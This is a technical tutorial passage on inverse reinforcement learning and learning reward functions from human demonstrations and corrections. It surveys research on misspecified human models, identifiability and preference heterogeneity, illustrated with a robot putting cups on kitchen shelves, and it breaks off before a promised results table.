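It is hard to change only one feature of a seven-jointed arm's motion by pushing it. Someone who pushes the arm to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup, and the robot then learns that they like tilted cups. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and they address it by assuming that each correction is meant to change a single feature.

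To find that feature, the robot could compute how adjusting each weight in turn would change its best path, then choose the weight whose effect is most like the correction. This is too slow to do during a push, so Losey and colleagues assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. If a push changes height by 0.4 and tilt by 0.1, on comparable scales, the original rule adds α(0.4, 0.1) to the weights and the new one adds α(0.4, 0).

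They first tried both rules on a simulated person who meant to lower the cup but also tended to pull it towards their own body. Over 100 simulations, this person had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average with the original rule and 3.56 with the new one. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two rules performed identically.

The second user study had twelve participants, eleven with technical backgrounds. Each used both rules on two tasks. The robot started one task with the wrong weight only for the cup's height above the table, and the other with wrong weights for both the cup's height and its angle.

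When both weights were wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the final weights significantly closer to the target. When only the height weight was wrong, the robot learned the cup's angle better but its height worse, perhaps because it discarded what some pushes revealed about height. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction with the one-feature rule, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. But they didn't push for less time or with less force, and the paths the robot followed were no better overall. Participants knew which rule the robot was using, so they may have adapted their pushes to it.

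The remedy assumes that a person can change one feature without changing another. But moving the cup from the upper shelf to the lower one always changes both features by the same amount, so the robot cannot tell whether the person likes the lower shelf or dislikes the upper one.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a similar problem with objects. Dragging a robot arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. In their method, the robot repeats the same motion while the person moves the objects until the motion is acceptable. Since the motion stays the same, only the moved objects can explain why it became acceptable.

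Ngui and colleagues tested four models on a task in which a robot had to avoid a laptop, while a cup beside it didn't matter. None of the models learned from corrections to the robot's motion that the laptop was the reason for them. One learned roughly the right rule after edits that moved the laptop away. The researchers generated all the corrections themselves, so it isn't yet clear whether other people would find this way of teaching natural.

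Speech can also resolve the ambiguity. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines pushes with natural language in one Bayesian update, which worked better than pushes alone in simulations and a user study. All these methods still need suitable features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) addresses corrections that no available feature explains.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

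A single estimate of θ gives no indication of how reliable it is. Suppose someone pushes an arm away from a laptop that stands near a table, and the robot learns to avoid both. It can't tell that it has good evidence about the laptop and poor evidence about the table. Losey and O'Malley replaced the fixed step size with one that depends on the robot's uncertainty:

θ ← θ + K(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

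This is an extended Kalman filter. P is the covariance matrix of the weights, which records how uncertain each one is and how their errors are related. M is how much the person's preferences may vary between corrections, N is the noise in the corrections, and H is how much the feature counts of the best path change when the weights change. After each correction, the robot replaces P with (I − KH)(P + M), where I is the identity matrix.

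With a single weight, and with H, N and the initial P all equal to 1, the step sizes are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on if preferences never change (M = 0). The robot learns quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If M = 0.1, the step size levels off at about 0.27, so the robot can still adapt if the person's preferences change, for example after a knee injury.

H is a problem for choices such as which shelf to put a cup on, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the best shelf unchanged. H is then zero, and the robot learns nothing. Losey and O'Malley's simulations used a variant that compares the best paths for several sets of weights, which can partly avoid this problem.

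The robot can use P to decide what to learn next. The update to P doesn't depend on what the person does, so the robot can calculate in advance which situation would reduce its uncertainty most. Losey and O'Malley's robot uses this calculation to choose its starting position, or where the laptop stands in a virtual scene. When nobody is there to correct it, the robot can also plan cautiously. It considers its estimate of the weights and, for each feature, two other sets of weights one standard deviation away. It then plans for the set that gives the lowest reward, so a robot that is unsure about the table avoids it.

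Losey and O'Malley compared the methods in 48 virtual scenes, using a simulated person instead of real participants. The simulated person moved only the worst point of each path. These corrections were biased, which violates the filter's assumptions, but the filter still learned faster than the preference perceptron. Choosing the scenes helped most when one weight was already well known and the other was uncertain.

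### Learning only the difference

A robot that arrives in a kitchen with a good policy may need to change only one habit. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, write the person's reward as the robot's existing reward plus a residual:

r_person = r + θ_R · f_R

Here f_R contains only the features on which the two rewards differ, which assumes that someone knows which features those are. The method can learn θ_R without knowing r because a MaxEnt policy's log probabilities already reflect its reward.

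For the cup, suppose the robot has weights of (2, 1) and the person, who can barely reach the upper shelf, has weights of (2, −1). The residual is (0, −2). The robot's policy gives the three places probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiplying the upper shelf's 24% by e⁻² and rescaling gives 84%, 4% and 11%, which are the person's own probabilities. This calculation doesn't require the robot to work out either weight for the lower shelf.

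In MEREQ, the person corrects the robot by temporarily taking over the controls. The gradient for θ_R is the person's residual feature counts minus those expected under the current policy. This is the full MaxEnt gradient, without the single-path shortcut, so the robot must estimate the expected counts by running its policy many times in a simulator, which causes a delay between rounds of correction.

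Chen and colleagues counted how many time steps of human control each method needed before the operator was intervening less than 5% of the time. The averages over three trials were:

| Task | MEREQ | MaxEnt, starting from the existing policy | MaxEnt, starting from a random policy | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated car in the right-hand lane | 654 | 1,270 | 2,482 | 864 |
| Pushing a bottle near its base | 423 | 564 | 879 | 450 |
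| Grasping a pillow by its centre | 149 | 234 | 376 | 456 |

MEREQ needed a quarter to a half fewer steps than MaxEnt with the same starting policy. Its lead on the bottle task over HG-DAgger, a form of behaviour cloning for human interventions, was well within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues report that MEREQ's advantage held for every task and threshold in tests with simulated experts, but in their own results for the bottle task with a 15% threshold, another cloning method needed fewer steps on average (1,290) than MEREQ (1,604).

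The simulated experts differed from the robot in only one feature per task, which suits a method that learns differences. In the human trials, one operator supervised each task, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the operator's skill and tolerance may have affected the results.

### What it means when nobody intervenes

MEREQ also learns from the time before an intervention. If the robot works undisturbed for a while before the operator takes over, the method treats the early part of that period as good behaviour, which made training more stable in simulation. The push rule doesn't learn while the person watches without intervening.

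A lack of correction can be hard to interpret, though. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, cite their earlier finding that people intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot looks more competent. In their new experiments, the timing of a correction helped a robot infer early on where the person was moving it, but added little once the robot had observed where the person let go.

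In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from a study in which 120 people supervised a robot arm. They assumed that each corrected path was better than the one it replaced, though not necessarily the best, and that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse before the person stepped in. They tested how well the learned values identified the goal of the task.

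A weighted sum of features did much worse than a small neural network using the same features. When the corrected and original paths were compared at matching moments, the weighted sum's error, measured as KL divergence, was 1.57, and the network's was 0.07. With comparisons from before the intervention, the errors were 2.10 and 0.16. The features described general properties of the motion, such as how direct or consistent it was, and better ones might have narrowed the gap. Still, the results are evidence from real corrections that a shallow reward model can miss much of what people respond to.

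## What the method assumes about the demonstrator

MaxEnt IRL uses a model of the person to infer the weights θ from their behaviour. It assumes that the person's choices are noisy to a fixed degree, that every option counts separately, that the features cover everything the person cares about, and that the person knows what their actions will lead to. Nobody fits this model exactly. Some departures from it make the robot's predictions inaccurate, while others leave the predictions intact but make θ a poor guide to what the person wants.

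### Careless people and weak preferences

The cup calculations have used a simplified formula. In full it is

P(ζ) = exp(β θ · f(ζ)) / Z

where β measures how consistently the person's choices follow the reward. Its inverse is the temperature. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they choose the best option almost every time. So far β has been 1.

The demonstrations determine only the product βθ. The ten cups gave weights of (1.79, 1.10) with β = 1, but β = 2 with (0.90, 0.55) and β = 0.5 with (3.58, 2.20) predict the same choices. The robot therefore cannot distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones, however many cups it watches.

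A wrong temperature doesn't matter if the robot only has to choose a shelf. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it leaves the ranking of policies correct, because it only multiplies the learned reward by a positive number. The error matters when the robot has to balance the choice of shelf against something the learned reward doesn't cover, such as disturbing someone in its way.

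A β that varies is a bigger problem. Suppose a person with weights of (2, 1) has β = 2 in the morning and 0.5 in the evening. They put 87% of cups on the lower shelf in the morning and 51% in the evening. If they put away half the cups at each time of day, a fit with a single β gives weights of (1.92, 0.74), so the upper shelf seems worth 39% as much as the lower one instead of half. The person would be equally happy with two cups on the upper shelf or with one on the lower shelf and one on the counter, but the robot would choose the second arrangement.

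Giving each time of day its own β fixes this. The robot can then learn that the person is four times as consistent in the morning as in the evening, though still not how consistent they are in absolute terms. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) notes that the right costs can already produce any distribution over courses of action, so extra parameters may look redundant. In the kitchen they would be redundant if the robot had separate weights for the morning and the evening. They help only because the robot assumes that the person wants the same thing at both times.

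### Two routes to one shelf

The formula makes the odds between two options depend only on those two options, whatever else is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows that it almost forces the exponential form. Let ψ(d) be the odds of choosing one option over another that is worse by d. The odds of A over B, multiplied by the odds of B over C, must equal the odds of A over C, so

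ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

If better options are always more likely, the only solution is ψ(d) = exp(βd). With only two options, any increasing function that keeps the odds consistent would work. The argument goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who wanted to describe human choice, in 1959. Pitis uses it to say how an artificial agent should choose, and warns that it fails when options resemble each other.

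Economists illustrate the problem with buses. If half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the formula predicts that a third will drive and a third will take each bus. But a second bus that differs only in colour shouldn't make anyone stop driving. The usual remedy is a nested model, in which people first choose between car and bus and then pick a bus.

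The table in the middle of the kitchen caused the same error in the offline fit. The two routes around it reduced the lower shelf's weight from ln 6 to ln 3. The predicted share of cups on that shelf is still 60%, but it falls to 43% if someone moves the table so that only one route remains. With n equivalent routes, the weight is ln(6/n). At n = 10 this is −0.51, so the robot would conclude that the person prefers the counter to the shelf they use most.

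Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each option's score by the number of options like it:

P(ζ) ∝ exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Σ s(ζ, ζ′)

The similarity s is highest when two courses of action have the same features, and falls towards zero as their features become more different. The two walks round the table have identical features, so each gets half its previous score. Together they count as one option, and the lower shelf's weight returns to ln 6.

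Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on 80 participants recruited online, who saw a grid with an obstacle between the start and the goal. One group could choose between equally short paths on the left and right, and 47.5% went left. The other group had two additional, similar paths on the right. The standard formula predicted that 23% of this second group would go left, and the corrected one predicted 47.5%. In fact, 41% did, which is significantly different from the first prediction but not from the second. With only 37 people in this group, though, the extra paths may still have drawn some people to the right.

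The correction also changes what a robot learns from a demonstration. With the standard formula, the robot learns too little when many alternatives resemble the demonstrated path and too much when few do. Bobu and colleagues checked this with twelve people who guided a robot arm carrying a mug. Since a program can't list every path the arm could take, it compares the demonstration with a random sample of them. When the task was to avoid a laptop, the corrected formula gave results that varied less from sample to sample, for samples of up to 100 paths. The advantage disappeared with 300 or more, and when the researchers combined all twelve people's demonstrations, the standard formula gave more consistent results.

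Someone also has to decide which routes count as similar. A person who likes the view from the window may care which side of the table they walk on, and a robot that treats the two routes as similar won't learn that preference.

Near-copies also affect rewards learned from people's comparisons of a language model's answers. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that adding near-copies of existing answers can substantially change the reward the standard method learns. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a reweighted version of the method avoids this if people's preferences change smoothly between similar answers.

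### Reasons that no feature records

If the person cares about something that no feature measures, the method attributes the effects of that preference to the features it has. Suppose someone pushes a robot arm away from their body, and the push also brings the arm closer to the table. A robot with a feature for height but none for distance from people will learn to carry cups low. Keeping a full distribution over θ doesn't help, because the distribution covers only weights on the existing features and assumes that some setting of those weights is right.

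Bobu and colleagues addressed this in their 2018 paper, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, by checking how efficient each push was. Someone who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down. If they push mostly sideways, they probably wanted something else. For a push u, the robot computes the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and estimates

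β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is 7 for a seven-jointed arm. If the smallest push has a squared size of 4 and the person's push 4.5, β̂ is 7. If the person's push has a squared size of 25, β̂ is only 0.17.

Bobu and colleagues collected sample pushes for which they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature. From these, the robot learns which values of β̂ to expect in each case, which lets it estimate the probability that a new push concerns something it can represent. The lower that probability, the more it shrinks its usual correction step. In a user study with a robot arm, this reduced unintended learning.

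The method protects the robot's existing weights, but it doesn't reveal what the person wanted. After the sideways push, the robot still has no feature for distance from people, so it will come too close again. A sideways push can also be a clumsy attempt to lower the cup, in which case the robot discards good evidence. To learn to keep its distance, the robot needs a new feature. It could learn one with a neural network, as Wulfmeier and colleagues did, although a few pushes provide little training data. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* instead uses language to change the features.

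### Mistaken beliefs about the kitchen

The soft Bellman equations use the real transition probabilities, so the method assumes that the person knows them. For example, a person with weights of (2, 1) might wrongly believe that the upper shelf is loose and that one in four cups placed there will fall and break. If a broken cup is worth −3 to them, the expected value of using the upper shelf seems to them to be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0, the same as the counter. They therefore use the lower shelf 79% of the time and the upper shelf and counter 11% each. A robot that correctly models the shelf as sound will infer weights of (2, 0). Its predictions will be correct for as long as the person holds the belief, but when the lower shelf is full, it will treat the upper shelf and the counter as equally good, even though the person would rather have the cup on the upper shelf.

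In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error by simulating people and changing one part of the equation for perfect planning at a time. Depending on the change, the simulated people were too optimistic, overestimated their control over chance events, looked only a few steps ahead, or felt losses more strongly than gains. The study used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so the inferred reward could not be checked against it.

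Chan and colleagues found that when the robot treated a biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior beliefs. The robot did better than the noisy model when it knew the type of bias, even without knowing its exact strength. In 20 randomly generated decision problems, every type of bias except the exaggerated response to losses could also make the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, if the robot modelled the bias correctly. These comparisons used the most informative strength of each bias.

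A demonstrator's mistake can be informative. Someone who wrongly thinks a shelf is loose will avoid it only if they mind broken cups, so a robot that knows about the false belief can learn from their choice whether they mind. It couldn't learn this from someone who knows the shelf is sound, because that person would use it either way.

### People who are still finding out

Someone who has just moved in may not know which shelf suits them. Their preferences are fixed, but their behaviour changes as they discover what they prefer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person. The person sees their own rewards, but the observer sees only the person's actions.

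The weakest assumption Abdel Sadek and colleagues make is that the learner's average regret goes to zero. The observer can then find the best option by assuming that it is whatever the learner did last. If the learner loses at most f(T) over T choices, the observer loses at most 1 + f(T). But the rest of the reward may stay hidden. A person who likes the lower shelf best and puts every cup there has no regret, whatever they think of the other two places. The paper proves that for any method of inference, there is such a learner for whom the error in the estimate of the full reward never shrinks.

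The observer can do more if the learner chooses by the softmax formula with a known β, using reward estimates that approach the truth. The observer can then count how often the person has taken each option so far and find the rewards that would produce those proportions. For the cup, this means repeating the offline fit after each demonstration. Suppose the person spreads the first ten cups evenly and from then on follows the 60%, 30% and 10% pattern. The effect of the early experiments shrinks slowly, so the fitted weight for the lower shelf is about 1.54 after 100 cups and 1.76 after 1,000, close to the correct 1.79. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved guarantees for the error in the rewards, and conjectured that some method can also match the learner's eventual choice probabilities with an error that grows only as √T.

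These results depend on the person's preferences staying fixed. If a knee injury changes those preferences, the person's choices change too. From the record of choices alone, a robot can't distinguish this from the person discovering that they had always liked the upper shelf.

### Demonstrators of unequal skill

Even when several demonstrators want the same thing, some will be better at the task than others. Fitting all their demonstrations with one β treats whatever most of them do as good, including a common mistake. Giving each demonstrator their own β helps, but still assumes that everyone's mistakes are softmax noise around the best behavior.

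Suppose an adult always puts cups on the lower shelf. A child wants them there too but leaves four out of five on the counter because the cupboard door is stiff. Suppose also that the upper shelf is not an option, and that the robot uses β = 5 for the adult and β = 0.1 for the child. When the lower shelf and the counter have equal weights, each of the adult's cups raises the lower shelf's weight by 2.5, and each of the child's lowers it by 0.03 on average. If the robot sees more than 83 of the child's cups for each of the adult's, it concludes that both people prefer the counter.

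*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative that doesn't need a model of the mistakes. Someone declares a limit εₖ on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best possible total reward. The method then keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit. Here the adult's limit would be 0. The child's would be 0.8 for a family that values only the lower shelf, if the rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. The adult's behaviour then rules out every reward that gives the counter the highest value, no matter how many cups the child leaves there.

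Kim and colleagues proved that adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining rewards, and that under some conditions the set converges to the correct rewards even if no demonstrator performs well. They also constructed datasets on which their own method's error is arbitrarily small, while the error of MaxEnt with a separate β for each demonstrator stays above a fixed size. This proves that MaxEnt can fail in this way, but not that it usually does.

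Their method needs limits that MaxEnt doesn't. If someone set the child's limit at 0.5, the method would reject a reward that values only the lower shelf. Even with the correct limits, a reward that values the shelf and the counter equally passes the test, so the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found returns. Kim and colleagues add rules to choose among the remaining rewards.

### What unlimited behaviour would settle

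A reward is identifiable if a robot that watched forever could determine it with certainty, assuming the person follows the model perfectly. Skalse and Abate proved that a MaxEnt demonstrator's reward is identifiable except for two kinds of change to the reward that don't affect the demonstrator's behavior.

One is potential shaping. Choose any number h(s) for each state and change the reward to

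R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Each state's number h is added when the person arrives and subtracted when they move on, so the differences between the totals for different courses of action stay the same. For example, let the cupboard have h = 200 and every other state 0, with no discounting. Walking to the cupboard now earns 200, and putting the cup on either shelf earns 200 less than before. The totals for all three courses of action are unchanged, so we can't tell from the person's choices whether they love walking to the cupboard and hate using the shelves.

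In the same kitchen this is harmless, because both rewards rank all policies in the same order. It can cause errors when the robot plans with a different discount factor. Suppose the person's weights are (−1, −2), so they prefer the counter to both shelves. A robot that has learned the shaped reward and plans with γ = 0.99 values the lower shelf at 200 + 0.99 × (−201) = 1.01 and the counter at 0, so it puts the cup on the shelf. With a larger h, a smaller change in γ would have the same effect.

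The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the average. Suppose one cup in ten breaks on the way to the upper shelf. A person who gets a reward of 1 whether or not the cup breaks will behave the same as a person who gets 2 for a safe arrival and −8 for a broken cup, although only the second minds breakages. If half the cups broke, the upper shelf would be worth 1 to the first person and −3 to the second. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Cao and colleagues that observing a person in several environments reduces this ambiguity.

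The two-weight model of the cup has neither problem, because it has no feature for reaching the cupboard or for breaking a cup. A short list of features can make the weights identifiable. But the designer has only assumed that the alternatives are false, and a person who does mind broken cups will still mislead the robot.

Skalse and Abate also studied how errors in the model of the person affect the learned reward. If the learned reward must rank every policy correctly, MaxEnt tolerates only a wrong temperature. They then allowed small errors in the learned reward, measuring the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a tiny mistake about the person's discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to an error of 0.5, which is close to learning an unrelated reward.

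Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as serious. Someone with weights of (0.01, 0) uses the lower shelf 33.6% of the time, and someone with the opposite preferences, (−0.01, 0), uses it 33.1% of the time. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof of this result relies on people who hardly care either way, and suggest excluding such rewards. All these theorems describe the worst case over every possible reward function. They show that a nearly correct model has no general guarantee, but not how often a robot with a few well-chosen features would go badly wrong.

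### Can behaviour separate wants from mistakes?

The robot's model of the person may be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the robot can't learn this model from behaviour along with the reward unless it makes further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits. The robot sees only the behaviour, and for any reward there is a planner that would produce that behaviour.

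Three odd explanations fit someone who always uses the lower shelf. They may want nothing and act this way regardless. They may be perfectly rational and want exactly what they do at each moment, including every slip. Or they may hate the lower shelf and be perfectly irrational, always choosing what they like least. The MaxEnt formula also allows this last explanation. With β = −1 and θ = (−2, −1), the product βθ is (2, 1), so the predictions are the same as for someone who likes both shelves. Watching the person in more kitchens might resolve the ambiguity about breakages, but it can't resolve this one, because the formula predicts the same behavior for both people in every kitchen.

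Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Here each explanation is a pair, made up of a planner and a reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour. The odd pairs need hardly any more than that, so they are close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

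A realistic explanation should be longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. A full account would have to explain why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that a realistic explanation is longer is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and they concede that in some contrived languages the realistic explanation would be the shortest.

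Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say this is "no reason for despair". People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest finding the smallest sufficient set. Requiring β to be positive is one such assumption, and it excludes a person who always does the opposite of what they want.

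Chan and colleagues found that a roughly correct model of a bias improved the inferred reward, which is somewhat encouraging in practice. But their robot was told which kind of bias to look for, and that is itself a normative assumption. Learning the biases from data is harder. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues met significant practical difficulties when they tried this in 2019. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls for richer models that include people's reasons for acting. A robot could ask for those reasons, but it would have to assume that the person is sincere and understands their own motives.

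MaxEnt may still infer a person's preferences correctly, but its results depend on an assumption about how people choose that no amount of observed behaviour can fully test.

### Prediction or preference

Because an offline fit matches the average feature counts, many of these failures don't show up in average predictions for the same kitchen.

| What goes wrong | Predictions in the same kitchen | θ as a preference |
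|---|---|---|
| β is constant but unknown | Unaffected | Right order, unknown strength |
| β varies | Right on average, wrong for morning or evening | Wrong relative strengths |
| Several routes to one place | Right for shelves, can be wrong for routes | Can have the wrong order |
| A feature is missing | Right on average, wrong for particular cups | Other weights absorb the missing reason |
| The person has false beliefs | Right while the beliefs last | Mixes beliefs with wants |
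| The person is still learning | Lag behind the person | Mixes experiments with wants |
| Demonstrators differ in skill | Right for the group, wrong for individuals | Can reward common mistakes |
| Shaped or redistributed reward | Unaffected | Can mislead in another kitchen |
| The person's planner is unknown | Unaffected | Can have the wrong sign |

Every entry in the last column is tolerable if a robot only needs to keep out of the person's way, but not if it puts cups away for them, or if someone wants to predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had hardly varied, past behaviour alone couldn't show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated people's preferences from how they bought and traded cars, and calculated that a lower car tax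 with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Researchers can use the existing records to check whether such a model fits behaviour under the old tax, but not to directly test its predictions for the new one.

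## What a single reward model learns from people who disagree

The adult and the child in the last example wanted the same thing and differed only in skill, but people who share a kitchen may also want different things. Suppose two people use a kitchen equally often. The first has weights of (2, −2), so they like the lower shelf and would rather leave a cup on the counter than put it on the upper shelf. The second has weights of (−2, 2) and wants the opposite. In a pooled fit, the robot fits one set of weights to all their demonstrations, as if they all came from one person.

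### Two people, one set of weights

| | Lower shelf | Upper shelf | Counter | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 87% | 2% | 12% | (2, −2) |
| Second person | 2% | 87% | 12% | (−2, 2) |
| Pooled fit | 44% | 44% | 12% | (1.33, 1.33) |

The pooled fit matches the average feature counts. Together, the two people use each shelf 3.76 times as often as the counter, so each shelf gets a weight of ln 3.76, or 1.33. These weights imply that people like both shelves, although each person dislikes one of them. They also differ from the average of the two people's weights, which is (0, 0). Observing more cups only reduces the uncertainty around (1.33, 1.33).

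This can happen even when the two groups differ in size. The pooled weight for the upper shelf is positive whenever people who share the second person's preferences supply more than about 12% of the cups, so the robot can infer that people like the upper shelf even when about 88% of them dislike it.

With one cup at a time, the pooled weights reproduce the choices perfectly. But a mixture of several MaxEnt distributions is generally not a MaxEnt distribution with a single θ. The difference appears when the robot sees two cups from the same person:

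| Where the two cups go | Actual share | Pooled prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the same shelf | 75% | 39% |
| One on each shelf | 3% | 39% |
| At least one on the counter | 22% | 22% |

No other θ would fix this. Under any single θ, the probability of "lower, lower" times that of "upper, upper" equals the probability of "lower, upper" times that of "upper, lower", because the two pairs have the same total reward. Here the first product is 0.14 and the second is 0.0002.

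The pooled predictions also fail when the kitchen changes. If the lower shelf is full, the pooled model predicts that 79% of cups will go on the upper shelf. The real figure is 50%, because the first person would use the upper shelf for 12% of cups and the second for 88%.

The pooled model is right about what the two people have in common. Both leave the cup out 12% of the time, and neither wants it left out if their favourite shelf is free. A pooled fit can therefore work well for preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as a driver's preference for shorter routes. But the robot has to choose a shelf, and whichever it picks, one person gains 2 and the other loses 2 compared with leaving the cup on the counter. If a unit of reward means the same for both people, the robot does no better on average than if it had left every cup out.

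### The cost of serving everyone alike

*From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for this loss when there are two options. The paper is about AI agents that plan and use tools for a user. For example, such an agent should plan a one-day trip in Tokyo around museums for one user and around anime for another.

Let z be the probability that a particular user prefers the first option to the second. An agent that treats everyone alike gives people the option they prefer with probability max(E[z], 1 − E[z]), where E is the average over users. An agent that knows each user's z can choose separately for each, which raises the probability to E[max(z, 1 − z)]. The difference is

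E|z − ½| − |E[z] − ½|

It is never negative, because the larger of z and 1 − z is a convex function of z.

For a choice between the two shelves, z is 0.98 for the first person and 0.02 for the second. A robot with an accurate model of each person picks the preferred shelf 98% of the time, and one that treats them alike does so 50% of the time, so the loss is 0.48.

Zhang and colleagues say that the loss is typically positive when preferences differ. However, there is a loss only when people's probabilities of preferring the lower shelf fall on different sides of ½. If one person prefers it with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.99, the loss is zero, since the lower shelf is the better choice for both. The average loss can also be small when the loss is large for a few people. If only one person in ten prefers the upper shelf, the average loss is 0.10, but that person's chance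 of getting the shelf they prefer falls from 98% to 2%.

The formula gives an upper bound on the gain from personalisation, because it assumes the robot already knows each person's z, which a real robot has to learn. It also measures only how often people get what they prefer, without accounting for how much they care.

### Sorting people into types

The usual remedy is to assume that there are several types of people, each with its own weights. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, fit a fixed number of types, K, to demonstrations that carry no labels. Type k has weights θₖ and makes up a share ρₖ of the population. If the robot knew everyone's type, it could fit each type separately, and if it knew the weights, it could work out everyone's type. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from random guesses and alternates between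 two steps:

1. Expectation: for each demonstration, compute the probability that it came from each type, which is proportional to ρₖ P(ζ | θₖ).
2. Maximisation: set each ρₖ to the average of these probabilities, and refit each θₖ to all the demonstrations, weighted by the same probabilities.

Suppose four people put away five cups each. Each person puts one cup on the counter and four on a shelf, two people using the lower shelf and two the upper. A pooled fit gives the lower and upper shelves weights of (0.69, 0.69). Suppose EM starts with two types in equal shares, with weights of (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Four cups on the lower shelf are e⁴, or 55, times as likely under the first type as under the second, so each lower-shelf user has a 98% probability of belonging to the first type. Refitting gives that type weights of (1.37, −2.63). In the next round the assignments are practically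 certain. The weight of each type's unused shelf then falls without limit, as in any offline fit without regularisation.

The initial guesses for the two types' weights must differ. If they were the same, everyone would belong equally to both types, and both sets of weights would converge to the fit for everyone's pooled demonstrations.

The robot also needs several cups that it knows came from the same person. If it has only one cup from each person, the 44%, 44% and 12% could come from two types or from one, and no number of cups will settle which. (In general, it takes three cups from each person to recover two types.)

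Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with puddles, using twelve demonstrations from two experts. One expert always avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. They allowed the algorithm five types, and it found two distinct ones and three copies. It sorted all twelve demonstrations correctly. For one route that either expert might have taken, it gave a 30% probability that the puddle-avoider had taken it.

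Once the types are known, the robot can use Bayes' rule to estimate which type a new person belongs to. If the two kitchen types are equally common and a newcomer puts one cup on the lower shelf, the odds are 55 to 1 that they belong to the first type. The robot then predicts an 85% chance that the next cup will go on the lower shelf. A robot that learned from scratch, with a step size of 1, predicted only a 53% chance after the same observation.

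Babeş-Vroman and colleagues choose an action by averaging the types' weights according to the probability that the newcomer belongs to each type. Here that gives (1.93, −1.93). This works for choosing an action because expected reward is linear in the weights, but it gives wrong predictions of where the newcomer will put cups. Before the first cup, the averaged weights are (0, 0), which would predict a third of cups in each place. Averaging each type's probabilities for the three places instead gives the correct prediction of 44%, 44% and 12%.

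Another experiment used a driving simulator, in which one person imitated four styles. The styles differed in whether the driver avoided or sought collisions and whether the driver cared about staying on the road. Given a new demonstration in one of the styles, the mixture earned more reward than either a learner that pooled all the data or one that used only the new demonstration. This is evidence that old data from different people can help, provided that the learner doesn't treat those people as one person.

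Researchers have also used the method to sort students into subtypes by how they behave while learning. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), that work used only 17 discrete features, and most methods of this kind cannot handle large continuous state spaces.

### When nobody knows how many types there are

EM requires the number of types, K, to be set in advance. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) avoids this by using a Dirichlet process. After M demonstrations, of which nₖ belong to type k, the next one belongs to type k with probability nₖ/(M + α) and to a new type with probability α/(M + α). A larger α makes new types more likely. With ten demonstrations of each of the two kitchen types and α = 1, the next demonstration has a 48% chance of belonging to each known type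 and a 5% chance of belonging to a new one.

They compared the methods on a simulated motorway with three driving styles and three demonstrations of each. The table shows how much value a plan based on the learned reward lost under the driver's true reward, averaged over ten datasets:

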